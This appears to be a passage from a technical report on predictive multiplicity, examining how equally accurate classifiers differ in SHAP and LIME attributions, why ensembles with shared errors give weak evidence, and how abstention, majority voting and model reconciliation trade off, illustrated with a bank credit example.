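The example shows that this can happen but not how often, because Biecek and colleagues designed the data and adjusted the models' settings and random seeds until the scores matched. The partial dependence curves may also exaggerate the practical differences between the models, because they include predictions for combinations that rarely occur when features are this strongly correlated, such as a high x₃ with a low x₁.

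### How SHAP treats linear models and trees

SHAP starts from the average prediction and adds the sample's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. It averages these changes over every order in which the features could be added. For a linear model, if SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, the result is simple:

attribution of feature j = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

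- wⱼ is the feature's weight in the model.
- xⱼ is its value for this sample.
- E[Xⱼ] is its average value.

The order makes no difference because a linear model adds the same amount for a feature whatever the other features are. For logistic regression, the formula applies to the weighted sum before the model turns it into a probability.

A tree can make the effect of one feature depend on another, which is called an interaction. Suppose the bank records only whether an applicant has a high balance and whether there are many recent inquiries. Each is true for half of the applicants, independently of the other. A tree gives a high risk only when both are true, and the bank fits a linear model to the same scores:

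linear score = 0.025 + 0.35 × high balance + 0.35 × many inquiries

| Balance | Inquiries | Tree's score | Linear score | Label from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | many | 0.90 | 0.725 | default |
| high | few | 0.20 | 0.375 | repay |
| low | many | 0.20 | 0.375 | repay |
| low | few | 0.20 | 0.025 | repay |

With a threshold of 0.5, the two models predict the same label for everyone. Now consider an applicant with a high balance and few inquiries. Both models have an average score of 0.375, and SHAP explains the tree's score of 0.20 as follows:

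1. If SHAP adds the balance first, the expected score rises by 0.175 to 0.55. Adding the inquiries then lowers it by 0.35 to 0.20.
2. If it adds the inquiries first, the expected score falls by 0.175 to 0.20. Adding the balance then changes nothing.
3. The average change is (0.175 + 0) / 2 = +0.0875 for the balance and (−0.35 − 0.175) / 2 = −0.2625 for the inquiries.

In the linear model, the attributions are +0.175 and −0.175. If the bank used the linear model, it would tell this applicant that the two features mattered equally, but with the tree it would say that the inquiries mattered three times as much. For someone with a low balance and few inquiries, the tree's attribution for the inquiries shrinks to −0.0875, while the linear model's is still −0.175.

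### Attributions across 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested how often such differences occur on 24 datasets with 4 to 856 features each, from areas such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Thackshanaramana trained five models on each dataset with default settings: three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression. Repeating this with three random seeds per dataset gave 360 models in total.

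Thackshanaramana kept only the test samples for which all five models predicted the same label, which were 68.3% of samples on average. For each of these samples, the study calculated the Spearman correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models. The correlation is 1 if two models rank the features identically and averages 0 for random rankings. Ten pairs of models and 9,351 samples gave 93,510 comparisons.

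The average correlation was 0.572, well above chance. But 35.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement, and 18.0% had one below 0.3. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one.

| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71–0.73 |
| Boosted trees and random forest | 0.59–0.61 |
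| Any tree model and logistic regression | 0.40–0.43 |

Overall, pairs of tree models averaged 0.676, and pairs that combined a tree model with logistic regression averaged 0.415. The difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The random forest's results show that the training method also matters within a model family.

The 35.4% figure depends on the mix of models. Six of the ten pairs contain two tree models, and the other four contain a tree model and logistic regression. The reported share below 0.5 was 55.6% for those four, so a study with a larger proportion of such pairs would probably have found a higher overall share.

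Differences in feature attributions could sometimes affect how people judge a model's fairness. For 200 people in the Adult income data, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same label, but at least one of their top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on education, sex and age. The values of the relationship feature include "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost could use much of the same information as sex without giving sex a high attribution. An auditor might still conclude from the attributions that only the logistic regression used sex.

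### What the comparison controls for

Thackshanaramana defines two models as "prediction-equivalent" if they give the same label to every sample in a dataset, but the experiment required a match on only one sample at a time. In this report's terms, it compared members of an agreement group, not models with the same prediction pattern. On nearly a third of the test samples, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others, so the results don't show how far attributions differ between models that always give the same labels.

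The performance condition is also loose. Thackshanaramana places all five models in the Rashomon set, although XGBoost averaged 82.7% accuracy and logistic regression averaged 79.2%. If those averages came from one dataset, a tolerance of three percentage points would exclude the logistic regression. Some of the difference in attributions may therefore reflect relationships that the less accurate model missed.

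Thackshanaramana also used different versions of SHAP across the model families, with TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, for logistic regression. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP on the same model varied little, so random noise can't explain the gap. But the two versions can treat missing features differently, and repeating each one wouldn't reveal a systematic difference between them.

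A smaller test on five datasets avoided this problem by explaining every model with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions near the sample. The average correlation was 0.658 for pairs of tree models and 0.580 for pairs of a tree and a linear model. The gap was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana points out that LIME's linear approximation probably hides some real differences, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

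Thackshanaramana gives most weight to another experiment, which used identical training and test data for every model on 20 datasets. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, with 61.9% of comparisons below 0.5. Every pair of XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that the model family causes the entire gap.

The perfect score probably means that each XGBoost model was compared with a copy of itself. With default settings, XGBoost uses every record and every feature to build each tree, so changing the seed does not change the model. A fairer comparison would use tree models that differ, as in the main study, where they averaged 0.676.

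A third experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations from two neural networks differed almost as much as those from a neural network and a tree. This fits the earlier evidence that new starting weights can change a network's attributions even when its predictions stay the same. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the result complicates the claim that model family determines the explanation. For a bank that uses neural networks, the random seed may affect explanations nearly as much as the model family does.

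### Would more data remove the difference?

Thackshanaramana offers a proof that the gap between trees and linear models would persist with unlimited data whenever the true relationship contains an interaction. The general idea is sound, because more data can't make a linear model fit an interaction it has no way to represent, but the proof is incomplete in several places.

One step in the argument is the claim that if two tree models predict the same labels, their attributions become identical as the data grow. This doesn't follow when SHAP explains the models' scores, as it normally does, rather than their labels. Suppose two trees reject everyone with a high balance and approve everyone else. Among the people rejected, one tree estimates a risk of 60% or 90% depending on recent inquiries, and the other does so depending on income. The trees' scores and attributions can then differ even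 though their labels always match. The claim holds if both trees learn the true probabilities, but matching labels don't guarantee that they will.

The proof also assumes that nearly identical attributions have nearly identical rankings. The networks that Müller and colleagues compared show that this can fail, and features that don't matter at all can end up in any order.

For trees and linear models, the argument relies on an interaction making some attributions positive in one model and negative in the other. In the bank's two-feature example, every attribution has the same sign in both models, even though the tree has learned an interaction. An interaction can still change how the features rank. If income's attribution were −0.2 in both models, it would have a larger effect than the inquiries in the linear model (−0.175) but a smaller one in the tree (−0.2625). The proof doesn't show that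 such reversals must happen.

A tree and a linear model can also give different attributions when no features interact. Suppose the youngest and oldest applicants have the highest risk. A tree can raise the score at both ends of the age range, while a linear model with age as a feature can only raise it at one end, so their attributions for age would differ. This conflicts with Thackshanaramana's statement that the gap is zero if each feature has a separate effect that simply adds to the others.

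### A reliability score for one sample

Thackshanaramana proposes measuring how stable an explanation is by averaging the correlation over all pairs of models that predict the same label for a sample:

R(x) = average Spearman correlation between the models' attributions for x

If classifiers A, B and C all predict that applicant 2 will default, and their pairwise correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then R is 0.6. Thackshanaramana recommends reporting the explanation with confidence if R is above 0.7, treating it as tentative if R is between 0.5 and 0.7, and not relying on any single model's explanation if R is below 0.5.

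To test the score R, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. The probability of agreement was 89.2% when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% when R was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so the score may work less well on other datasets.

The average can also hide a split between families. Suppose four tree models have correlations of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with a logistic regression. R is then (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.62, a moderate value, even though the logistic regression's explanation is very different from those of the trees. Adding more such trees would raise R further. The bank could show the split by reporting separate averages for pairs within families and pairs between them.

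The correlation between XGBoost's and logistic regression's explanations for a defendant in the COMPAS data should be 0.6, not the 0.30 that the paper gives. XGBoost ranks the four features that appear in both lists as prior convictions, age, charge degree and sex, while logistic regression ranks them as age, prior convictions, sex and charge degree. Those rankings have a correlation of 0.6, so the example does not show substantial disagreement, which requires a correlation below 0.5.

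### Averaging attributions over good models

If accurate models give different explanations, a user could average them. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested whether this brings attributions closer to the true relationship in data simulated from a known formula. In the original version of the study, they averaged attributions over ten neural networks, each with an AUC of at least 0.9. Averaging significantly improved LIME's results for the direction of features' effects and their order of importance, but made no significant difference to SHAP's results.

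A later revision extended the test to 81 simulated datasets and several model families. For each dataset, Ragodos and colleagues took the ten most accurate models, all within three percentage points of the best, and compared their average attributions with those of the best model. Averaging significantly improved LIME's ranking of features but not SHAP's. The main text reports an improvement in the direction of effects in SHAP, but the appendix reports a significant decline. The study therefore doesn't establish that averaging SHAP values across model families helps.

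In one dataset, the most important feature in one model ranked only 11th out of 20 in another. An average would place such a feature somewhere in between, which may not describe any of the models well. If all the SHAP values use the same background data and scale, their average is the correct attribution for a combined model that averages the ten models' scores, but it doesn't explain the decision of a bank that uses only one of the ten models.

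Disagreement between the models was more informative than their average. Ragodos and colleagues measured how similarly the ten models ranked the features on each dataset, and how closely the SHAP ranking matched the one from the true formula. The correlation between the two was 0.792, but it was only 0.088 when they used the models' agreement on predicted labels instead. For LIME, the correlations were 0.695 and 0.023. On these datasets, agreement among good models on the labels was almost unrelated to whether their ranking of the features was right.

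## What agreement between models can be used for

When all five of a bank's accurate classifiers predict that an applicant will default, the bank can safely reject the applicant without further checks only if the classifiers rarely make the same mistake. When the classifiers disagree, the bank can leave the decision to a person, combine the predictions or correct the classifiers.

### How much confidence agreement adds

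Suppose five classifiers are each right about 80% of applicants, both among those who will default and among those who will repay. If all five predict default, Bayes' rule gives the odds that they are right:

odds after = odds before × P(all five predict default, if the applicant will default) / P(all five predict default, if the applicant will repay)

Suppose five classifiers each predict default for 80% of the applicants who default and 20% of those who don't. If the classifiers err independently, all five are 0.8⁵ / 0.2⁵ = 1,024 times as likely to predict default for an applicant who defaults as for one who doesn't. When half of all applicants default, the odds of default before seeing the predictions are 1 to 1, so five predictions of default raise the probability from 50% to 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%.

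Now suppose that 10% of applicants have misleading records, and all five classifiers misclassify them. For everyone else, each classifier errs independently one time in nine, so each is still 80% accurate overall. All five are right about 0.9 × (8/9)⁵ = 49.9% of applicants and wrong about 10.0%. The ratio of correct to incorrect unanimous predictions falls from 1,024 to about 5.

| Share of applicants who default | One classifier predicts default | Five agree, independent errors | Five agree, shared errors |
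|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 20% | 50% | 99.6% | 56% |

When classifiers share errors, five matching predictions are little better evidence than one. Adding more classifiers would not help. If half of applicants default and ten classifiers agree, they are right only 73% of the time, because all ten rarely avoid independent mistakes, while the misleading records still cause all ten to err.

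In this example, the correlation between two classifiers' errors is 0.44. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar average, 0.391, for nine language models acting as judges, and converts it into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391)

Five judges count as about 1.96 votes, and adding more such judges would never raise the count above about 2.6. Using 1.96 votes instead of five in Bayes' rule gives a probability of 94%, well above the 83% in the table. The average correlation doesn't determine how often all the models fail together, so the bank would have to measure that on held-out records.

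*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the shared-error floor as the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer, which is 10% in the example. No measure of agreement can detect those mistakes because, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out, a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. How often a panel splits can still show that its members share errors. The five classifiers would be unanimous about 33% of applicants if their errors were independent, but they are unanimous about 60%. Easy cases also make unanimity more common, so the bank would have to adjust for difficulty before concluding that the classifiers share errors.

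### Accuracy when models agree and when they don't

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of networks per dataset with different starting weights and grouped them into ensembles of ten. An ensemble gave an answer only if at least nine of its members agreed. The published accuracies and abstention rates imply the following approximate figures:

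| Dataset | Share of samples without an answer | Accuracy when at least nine agree | Accuracy of the most common label otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29% | 81% | 58% |
| Adult income | 4% | 86% | 53% |
| Taiwanese credit defaults | 4% | 83% | 56% |
| Warfarin doses | 5% | 69% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6% | 94% | 54% |

Agreement helps identify the more reliable predictions. On the credit and income data, when the networks disagreed, the most common label was right only slightly more than half the time. But such disagreement is rare on most of these datasets, so most mistakes occur on samples where the networks mostly agree. On the Adult data, about 87% of the ensembles' mistakes were on people for whom at least nine networks agreed.

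Agreement can be a much weaker signal on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight answers from the same language model to each medical question in a set.

| Question set | Share with eight matching answers | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On the hardest set, unanimous answers were wrong almost four times out of five. The answers came from asking one model repeatedly, so the figures can't show how often eight separately trained models would be wrong together.

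Asking the model to reconsider helped only when it received new information. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the model received retrieved evidence against its answer, it changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones on the first three question sets. The evidence helped to separate wrong answers from correct ones, but the model kept at least 73% of the wrong answers.

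### Abstaining or asking a person

Black and colleagues' ensembles use a statistical test to decide whether to answer. The test compares the counts of the two most common labels, and the ensemble abstains unless the lead is larger than a fair coin would usually produce. At a 5% significance level, at least nine of ten networks must agree, or 15 of 20. Five networks can't pass even if they all agree, because five coin tosses all match 6.25% of the time, so ensembles of five abstained on every sample.

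With the test, an ensemble has at most a 5% chance of answering with a label other than the one most networks from the same training procedure would give. That majority label can still be wrong, and Black and colleagues distinguish between preventing inconsistent predictions and avoiding uncertain ones.

In experiments on the German Credit dataset, at least two of 24 single networks disagreed on 57% of the test samples, while 24 ensembles of ten networks each never gave conflicting answers. These ensembles abstained on 29% of samples, and ensembles of 20 networks abstained on 17%. One ensemble can still abstain where another answers, so one might reject an applicant whom another would refer for human review.

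*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) sets a minimum level of self-consistency instead. With a minimum of 0.75, only applicant 1 of the bank's four would get an automatic decision. The paper proves that abstaining raises self-consistency, but this follows from the paper's way of counting conflicts, in which an abstention never conflicts with a label. The bank would need to check separately whether the remaining decisions were more accurate.

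Sending more contested cases to a person leaves fewer errors undetected but requires more reviewing. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* examines this trade-off using its consistency score. Without review, 17.4% of the BERT ensemble's paraphrase judgements were wrong. Sending every case with a score below 0.25 to an expert reduced the share of undetected errors to almost zero, assuming the expert is always right.

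The study limits the share of cases sent for review to the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, and picks the highest threshold that stays within that limit. Across all the tasks, this rule left undetected errors in about 5% of cases. For the paraphrase task, the limit is about 32% of cases. With a similar limit, a bank that receives 10,000 applications a month would have to decide whether it could afford thousands of reviews.

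People can also respond badly when a model withholds its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who assessed patients for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The researchers withheld predictions they had checked were mostly wrong, so the test doesn't depend on how well a model can detect its own errors. Withholding them reduced the harm from trusting bad advice, but clinicians missed more of the patients' conditions.

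### Combining the predictions

A majority vote works best when the models that are wrong choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Choosing models with different origins may not prevent shared errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs of models agreed on errors 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, whether or not they shared a pre-training lineage.

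Combining models can still make decisions less sensitive to the training data, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. The standard method is subbagging, which trains each model on a random part of the data and combines the predictions. Edelhertz and colleagues tested whether a Rashomon set could do the same job without training on partial data:

1. Find up to about 5,000 good decision trees.
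2. Remove trees whose predictions for the test samples are identical to another tree's.
3. Cluster the remaining lists of predictions with k-means.
4. Take a majority vote within each cluster, then combine the clusters' predictions in a final vote.

They then repeated the procedure many times, changing the training data each time, and measured each sample's instability, the share of repetitions in which its label changed. The table gives the average instability over all test samples, followed by the instability of the least stable sample.

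| Dataset | Change to the training data | Single tree | Subbagging | Rashomon ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | remove 1,000 of 7,844 records | 4.1%, 59.0% | 0.5%, 55.5% | 0.5%, 61.5% |
| Artificial data | remove 25 of 204 records | 27.5%, 96.0% | 3.3%, 86.0% | 8.0%, 69.0% |
| COMPAS | resample all records | 9.1%, 62.0% | 6.7%, 57.0% | 5.2%, 69.0% |

The Rashomon ensemble had the same average instability as subbagging on the loan data and a lower average on COMPAS, but its least stable sample was less stable than subbagging's on both. Edelhertz and colleagues designed the artificial data to have many conflicting good models, yet subbagging had the lower average instability on it. Compared with a single tree, both ensembles barely changed accuracy on the loan and COMPAS data but raised it from 78% to about 97% on the artificial data.

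When the researchers resampled the loan data, average instability fell from 2.9% with every tree voting to 2.5% without duplicates and 1.9% with 50 clusters. They used this comparison to choose the number of clusters, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it would on new data.

The ensemble works because removing a record changes the trees' losses but not the trees themselves. Trees that remain within the tolerance vote as before, which reduces the effect of the missing record. But combining the trees has no benefit if they all make nearly the same predictions.

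More disagreement doesn't reliably produce more stability, and both subbagging and Rashomon ensembles can make a stable model less stable. In a study of causes of death, subbagging raised a decision tree's average instability from 0.2% to 1.3% when the researchers removed one record at a time, but lowered it from 31.7% to 12.5% when they resampled all the data. Subbagging adds noise because it uses a limited number of random subsets. Rashomon ensembles don't have this randomness, but small changes in the data can push trees across the cutoff for inclusion. Building a Rashomon ensemble also requires an algorithm that finds the good models, which Edelhertz and colleagues had only for small trees and datasets with few features. They conclude that Rashomon ensembles aren't a general substitute for subbagging.

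They also tested a rule that returns more than one label when the leading labels are nearly tied. On the loan data, adding this rule reduced subbagging's average instability from 0.5% to 0.1% and the Rashomon ensemble's from 0.5% to 0.2%. If a bank uses only two labels, returning both amounts to abstaining.

### Correcting the models

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, by Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, uses three methods, separately or together, to edit the models' predictions until they mostly agree. It starts with the 25 models that have the lowest Brier scores on a validation set.

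**Outlier correction** changes labels to which the models assign a very low probability. Its inputs are the recorded labels, the models' average prediction for each training and validation record, and two thresholds. Suppose the lower threshold is 5% and the models give a borrower who defaulted an average default risk of 3%. The method changes the label to repayment if the record is in the training set, after which the models can be retrained, or to 0.03 if it is in the validation set. The method doesn't check whether the original label was wrong, so it can erase a real default that nobody could have predicted.

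**Local patching** looks for models that are consistently too high or too low near a particular sample. It uses the sample's nearest neighbours in the validation set:

1. For each neighbour, subtract the model's prediction from the actual outcome.
2. If a large enough share of these differences have the same sign, average the differences with that sign.
3. Add this average to the model's prediction for the sample, keeping the result between 0 and 1.
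4. Keep the change only if it doesn't increase the Brier loss on the neighbours.

Suppose a model gives an applicant and five neighbours a 30% risk each, and four of the neighbours defaulted. The difference for each of those four is +0.7, so the patch raises the applicant's risk to 100%. The loss on the neighbours falls from 0.41 to 0.20, so the method accepts the patch. A prediction of 80% would have reduced the loss to 0.16, but the method overshoots because it calculates the patch without the neighbour who repaid. If the model had started at 80%, step 4 would have rejected the change. Haghighat and colleagues used five neighbours and acknowledge that this was probably too few.

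**Pairwise reconciliation** builds on a framework by Roth and colleagues, who argued that when two models differ substantially over a group of samples, at least one must be improvable there. The method takes the pairs of models that differ most on the validation set and works through them:

1. Find the records on which one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than a set amount. Do the same in the other direction, and keep the larger group. Skip the pair if this group is too small.
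2. Select the model with the higher Brier loss on these records.
3. Shift its predictions towards both the actual outcomes and the original average of all the models.
4. Accept the shift only if it lowers the model's loss on these records by at least a set amount.
5. Apply an accepted shift to test samples on which the two models differ in the same direction.
6. Repeat until the models are close enough, no further shift passes, or the method reaches its limit on repetitions.

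For example, suppose B predicts a 60% risk for a group of applicants and C predicts 30%, while the average prediction of all the models is 44% and the actual default rate is 40%. B has a higher loss than C. If the method gives equal weight to the outcomes and the average, it shifts B's prediction by 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.60) + 0.5 × (0.44 − 0.60) = −0.18. This lowers B's prediction to 42% and its loss from 0.28 to 0.24.

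The table shows the results on four datasets. Folk Mobility and Folk Travel use American census data to predict whether people moved house and how long they travel to work. Disagreement here is the share of samples on which two models' probabilities differ by more than five percentage points. All figures are percentage changes relative to the results of averaging the unedited models' predictions.

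| Dataset | Best single model: accuracy | Reconciliation: accuracy | Reconciliation: disagreement | All three methods: accuracy | All three methods: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.4% | +0.3% | −99.7% | +0.3% | −98.8% |
| COMPAS | +0.4% | −0.7% | −99.8% | −0.7% | −99.0% |
| Folk Mobility | −0.1% | +1.0% | −90.5% | +0.9% | −87.7% |
| Folk Travel | +2.6% | +2.6% | −96.1% | +2.4% | −95.6% |

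Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy. But it clearly beat the best single model only on Folk Mobility, so its main benefit is consistency. Local patching alone reduced disagreement by 19–40% and lowered accuracy on all four datasets.

Haghighat and colleagues recommend combining the methods, because reconciliation can't correct a bias that all the models share. As evidence, they report that patching did more to improve a measure of how closely predictions match the outcomes of similar people. That measure favours extreme predictions. If four of five similar applicants defaulted, a prediction of 100% scores better than one of 80%. A simple majority vote, with the share of votes as the probability, scored better than any of their methods on every dataset.

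### Whether forced agreement hides uncertainty

Editing the models can remove disagreement that may be informative. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* argues that disagreement between good models is more likely to reflect real uncertainty in the data than random instability. If the bank's models put an applicant's risk anywhere from 20% to 80%, and editing moves every estimate to 48%, a loan officer who sees only the edited estimates can't tell how much the result depended on the choice of model.

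Haghighat and colleagues answer that their edits have to pass a test on validation data. Reconciliation changes a model only if the change brings its predictions closer to the actual outcomes, so models aren't changed just to make them agree. This is a good answer when the validation set is large and independent. But the experiments also used the same set to select the 25 models, tune the thresholds and find the disagreements, so some edits may fit its random noise. Outlier correction weakens the test further by replacing some validation labels with the models' own predictions.

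Even when models agree on a probability, that probability can show that the outcome is uncertain, as a risk of 48% does. Editing the predictions removes the evidence that the models originally differed, but the bank could keep it by storing the original predictions alongside the edited ones.

### Statements about features that all good models support

Models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-label classifier, there is another that gives every input the same label but has almost entirely different gradients. In their experiments, combining networks by averaging roughly doubled the similarity of attributions on the main measures. But an average still ranks every feature, even when the individual models rank them differently.

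In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep only the statements on which every good model agrees. They first check that all the models place the sample's prediction on the same side of the average. They then drop any feature that raises the prediction in one model and lowers it in another. Of the remaining features, one counts as more important than another only if its attribution has the larger absolute value in every model.

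Suppose classifiers A, B and C, which all predict that applicant 2 will default, are the whole Rashomon set and give these attributions:

| Feature | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid balances | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| Recent inquiries | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Low income | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

In all three models, each feature raises the risk, and balances and inquiries each matter more than income. B ranks balances and inquiries in the opposite order from the other two, so the result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves this pair unranked. Averaging the attributions would have ranked balances first. If a looser tolerance admitted a fourth model with an attribution of −0.02 for income, income would drop out of the explanation.

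If the tolerance is loose, there may be almost no statements that hold for every model. Laberge and colleagues therefore plot the share of possible statements that still hold at each tolerance, and choose a tolerance where a slight increase wouldn't remove many more. For additive models and some kernel models, they calculate the lowest and highest attribution across the entire set, so their statements hold for every model within the tolerance. For random forests, they cover a large part of the set.

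The method was applied to house prices with 15 features, and a model counted as good if its error was within $200 of the lowest. For the cheapest house, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative attribution, but the sign differed among the other good models, so the method left it out. For a house that sold for $466,000, every good model ranked the quality of the building as the most important feature, but all of them predicted too low a price, between $350,000 and $415,000.

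The method can also prevent overconfident claims about discrimination. Laberge and colleagues modelled COMPAS risk scores and compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with a 54-year-old white defendant. The best-fitting model attributed part of the younger man's higher score to race. Some models with a loss only 2% higher gave race the opposite sign, but all the models ranked age first. This doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, because the models only approximate its scores using seven features, while COMPAS considers 137 factors.

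### Opportunity or arbitrariness

Researchers disagree about whether having many good models is mainly useful or mainly troubling. Rudin and colleagues emphasise that it lets developers choose among equally accurate models. A bank, for example, can choose one that is simpler, treats groups more equally or never predicts a lower risk for someone because they missed more payments. On the FICO data, they found a decision tree with seven leaves, small enough for a loan officer to check every rule by hand. Its accuracy was about 72%, close to that of boosted trees and a neural network.

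Some researchers argue that governments should make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, because complex models often have no advantage when outcomes are noisy. They also suggest that regulators could search a Rashomon set to test a company's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate.

The case against concerns the person who receives the decision. If one model rejects an applicant and an equally accurate one would approve the same person, a bank can't justify the rejection by pointing to accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call this a "crisis of justifiability". Marx and colleagues found 44% ambiguity for COMPAS, which suggests that many people could be in this position. Hsu and Calmon give the example of a student who loses an educational opportunity because of an arbitrary choice of model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes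 that changes in the training data can also affect some people's predictions so much that the decisions are effectively arbitrary.

The two positions are compatible because one is about choosing a model and the other about its effect on an individual. A bank that picks the simplest or fairest accurate model can explain its choice, which is better than keeping whichever model scored highest by a fraction of a point. But several models may meet the same standard. The 78 Catalan recidivism models, for example, all met the same fairness requirement but gave conflicting predictions for about 30% of people. Adding criteria narrows the choice, but some people's results can still depend on which of the remaining models the institution uses.
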